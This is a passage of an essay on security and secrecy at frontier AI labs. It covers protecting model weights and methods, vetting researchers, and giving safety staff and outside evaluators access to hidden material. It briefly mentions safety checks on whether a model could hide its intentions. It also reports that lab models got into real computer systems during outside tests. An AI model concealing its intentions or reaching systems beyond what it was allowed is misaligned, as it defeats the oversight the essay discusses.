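This is a good answer for weights but a less convincing one for methods, as the later RAND study, which Nevo also co-wrote, makes clear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for methods, because protecting something that exists in conversations and documents means restricting much more of people's daily work. A lab could protect only a few methods at level 5, with a few dozen people knowing each one. But if those people can't discuss their work with the rest of the lab, the others may not be able to build on it.

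Vetting would shrink the pool of researchers further. Thorough background checks can take months or years, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. For the most sensitive methods, level 5 would limit access to people cleared by a single country. A site in the United States might then lose many of its best people to labs outside it, and those labs could take the lead. Microsoft's experience in China suggests that even a rich employer can't count on people to move.

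The compromise Nevo describes may work without a common campus. Each lab could put a small group behind strict controls and leave everyone else in San Francisco. The labs would lose the chance to share the costs, but they would avoid the mass relocation and the danger of keeping several labs' secrets together.

### Access for safety staff and outside evaluators

Strict secrecy can be dangerous. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later described how workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who had not been told what they were handling, were storing material in quantities that risked a nuclear accident. The army let Feynman explain the physics only after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The engineers then redesigned the plant.

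Safety staff at an AI lab often need information from several teams. Someone checking whether a model could hide its intentions may have to know how one team trained it, what another team's tests found and how a third plans to use it. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive groups work in only one of them at a time, so the lab would have to make exceptions for safety reviewers or accept weaker reviews. Each exception would give one person sensitive information from several groups. The dismissals at OpenAI also show how easily the handling of sensitive information can become a dispute about safety work.

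Anthropic has chosen broader internal access in at least one case. It removes some details from the public version of its safety roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees, who may number in the thousands. This makes it easier for staff to notice when the company misses its own goals, but makes the removed details harder to keep secret.

Outside evaluators can work under secrecy too. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic shared five passages of its risk report that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier report, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, METR saw all the hidden text and could comment on whether the company had good reason to hide it. Without that kind of check, a company can use secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding.

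Evaluators still depend on the lab's permission. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after its models got into real computer systems during outside tests in 2026. It resumed them once testers had agreed to stricter practices. The pause was reasonable, but it kept outsiders from running those tests at a worrying time.

Some security measures help with safety. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends restricting even a chief executive's ability to get around the company's rules on use, which would make it harder for a small group to misuse the model in secret. Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outsiders usually get. At a guarded site, such evaluators could work for several labs at once and publish their conclusions without the methods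 behind them. They would need a right of entry that no single lab could withdraw; otherwise, the lab with the most to hide could shut them out.
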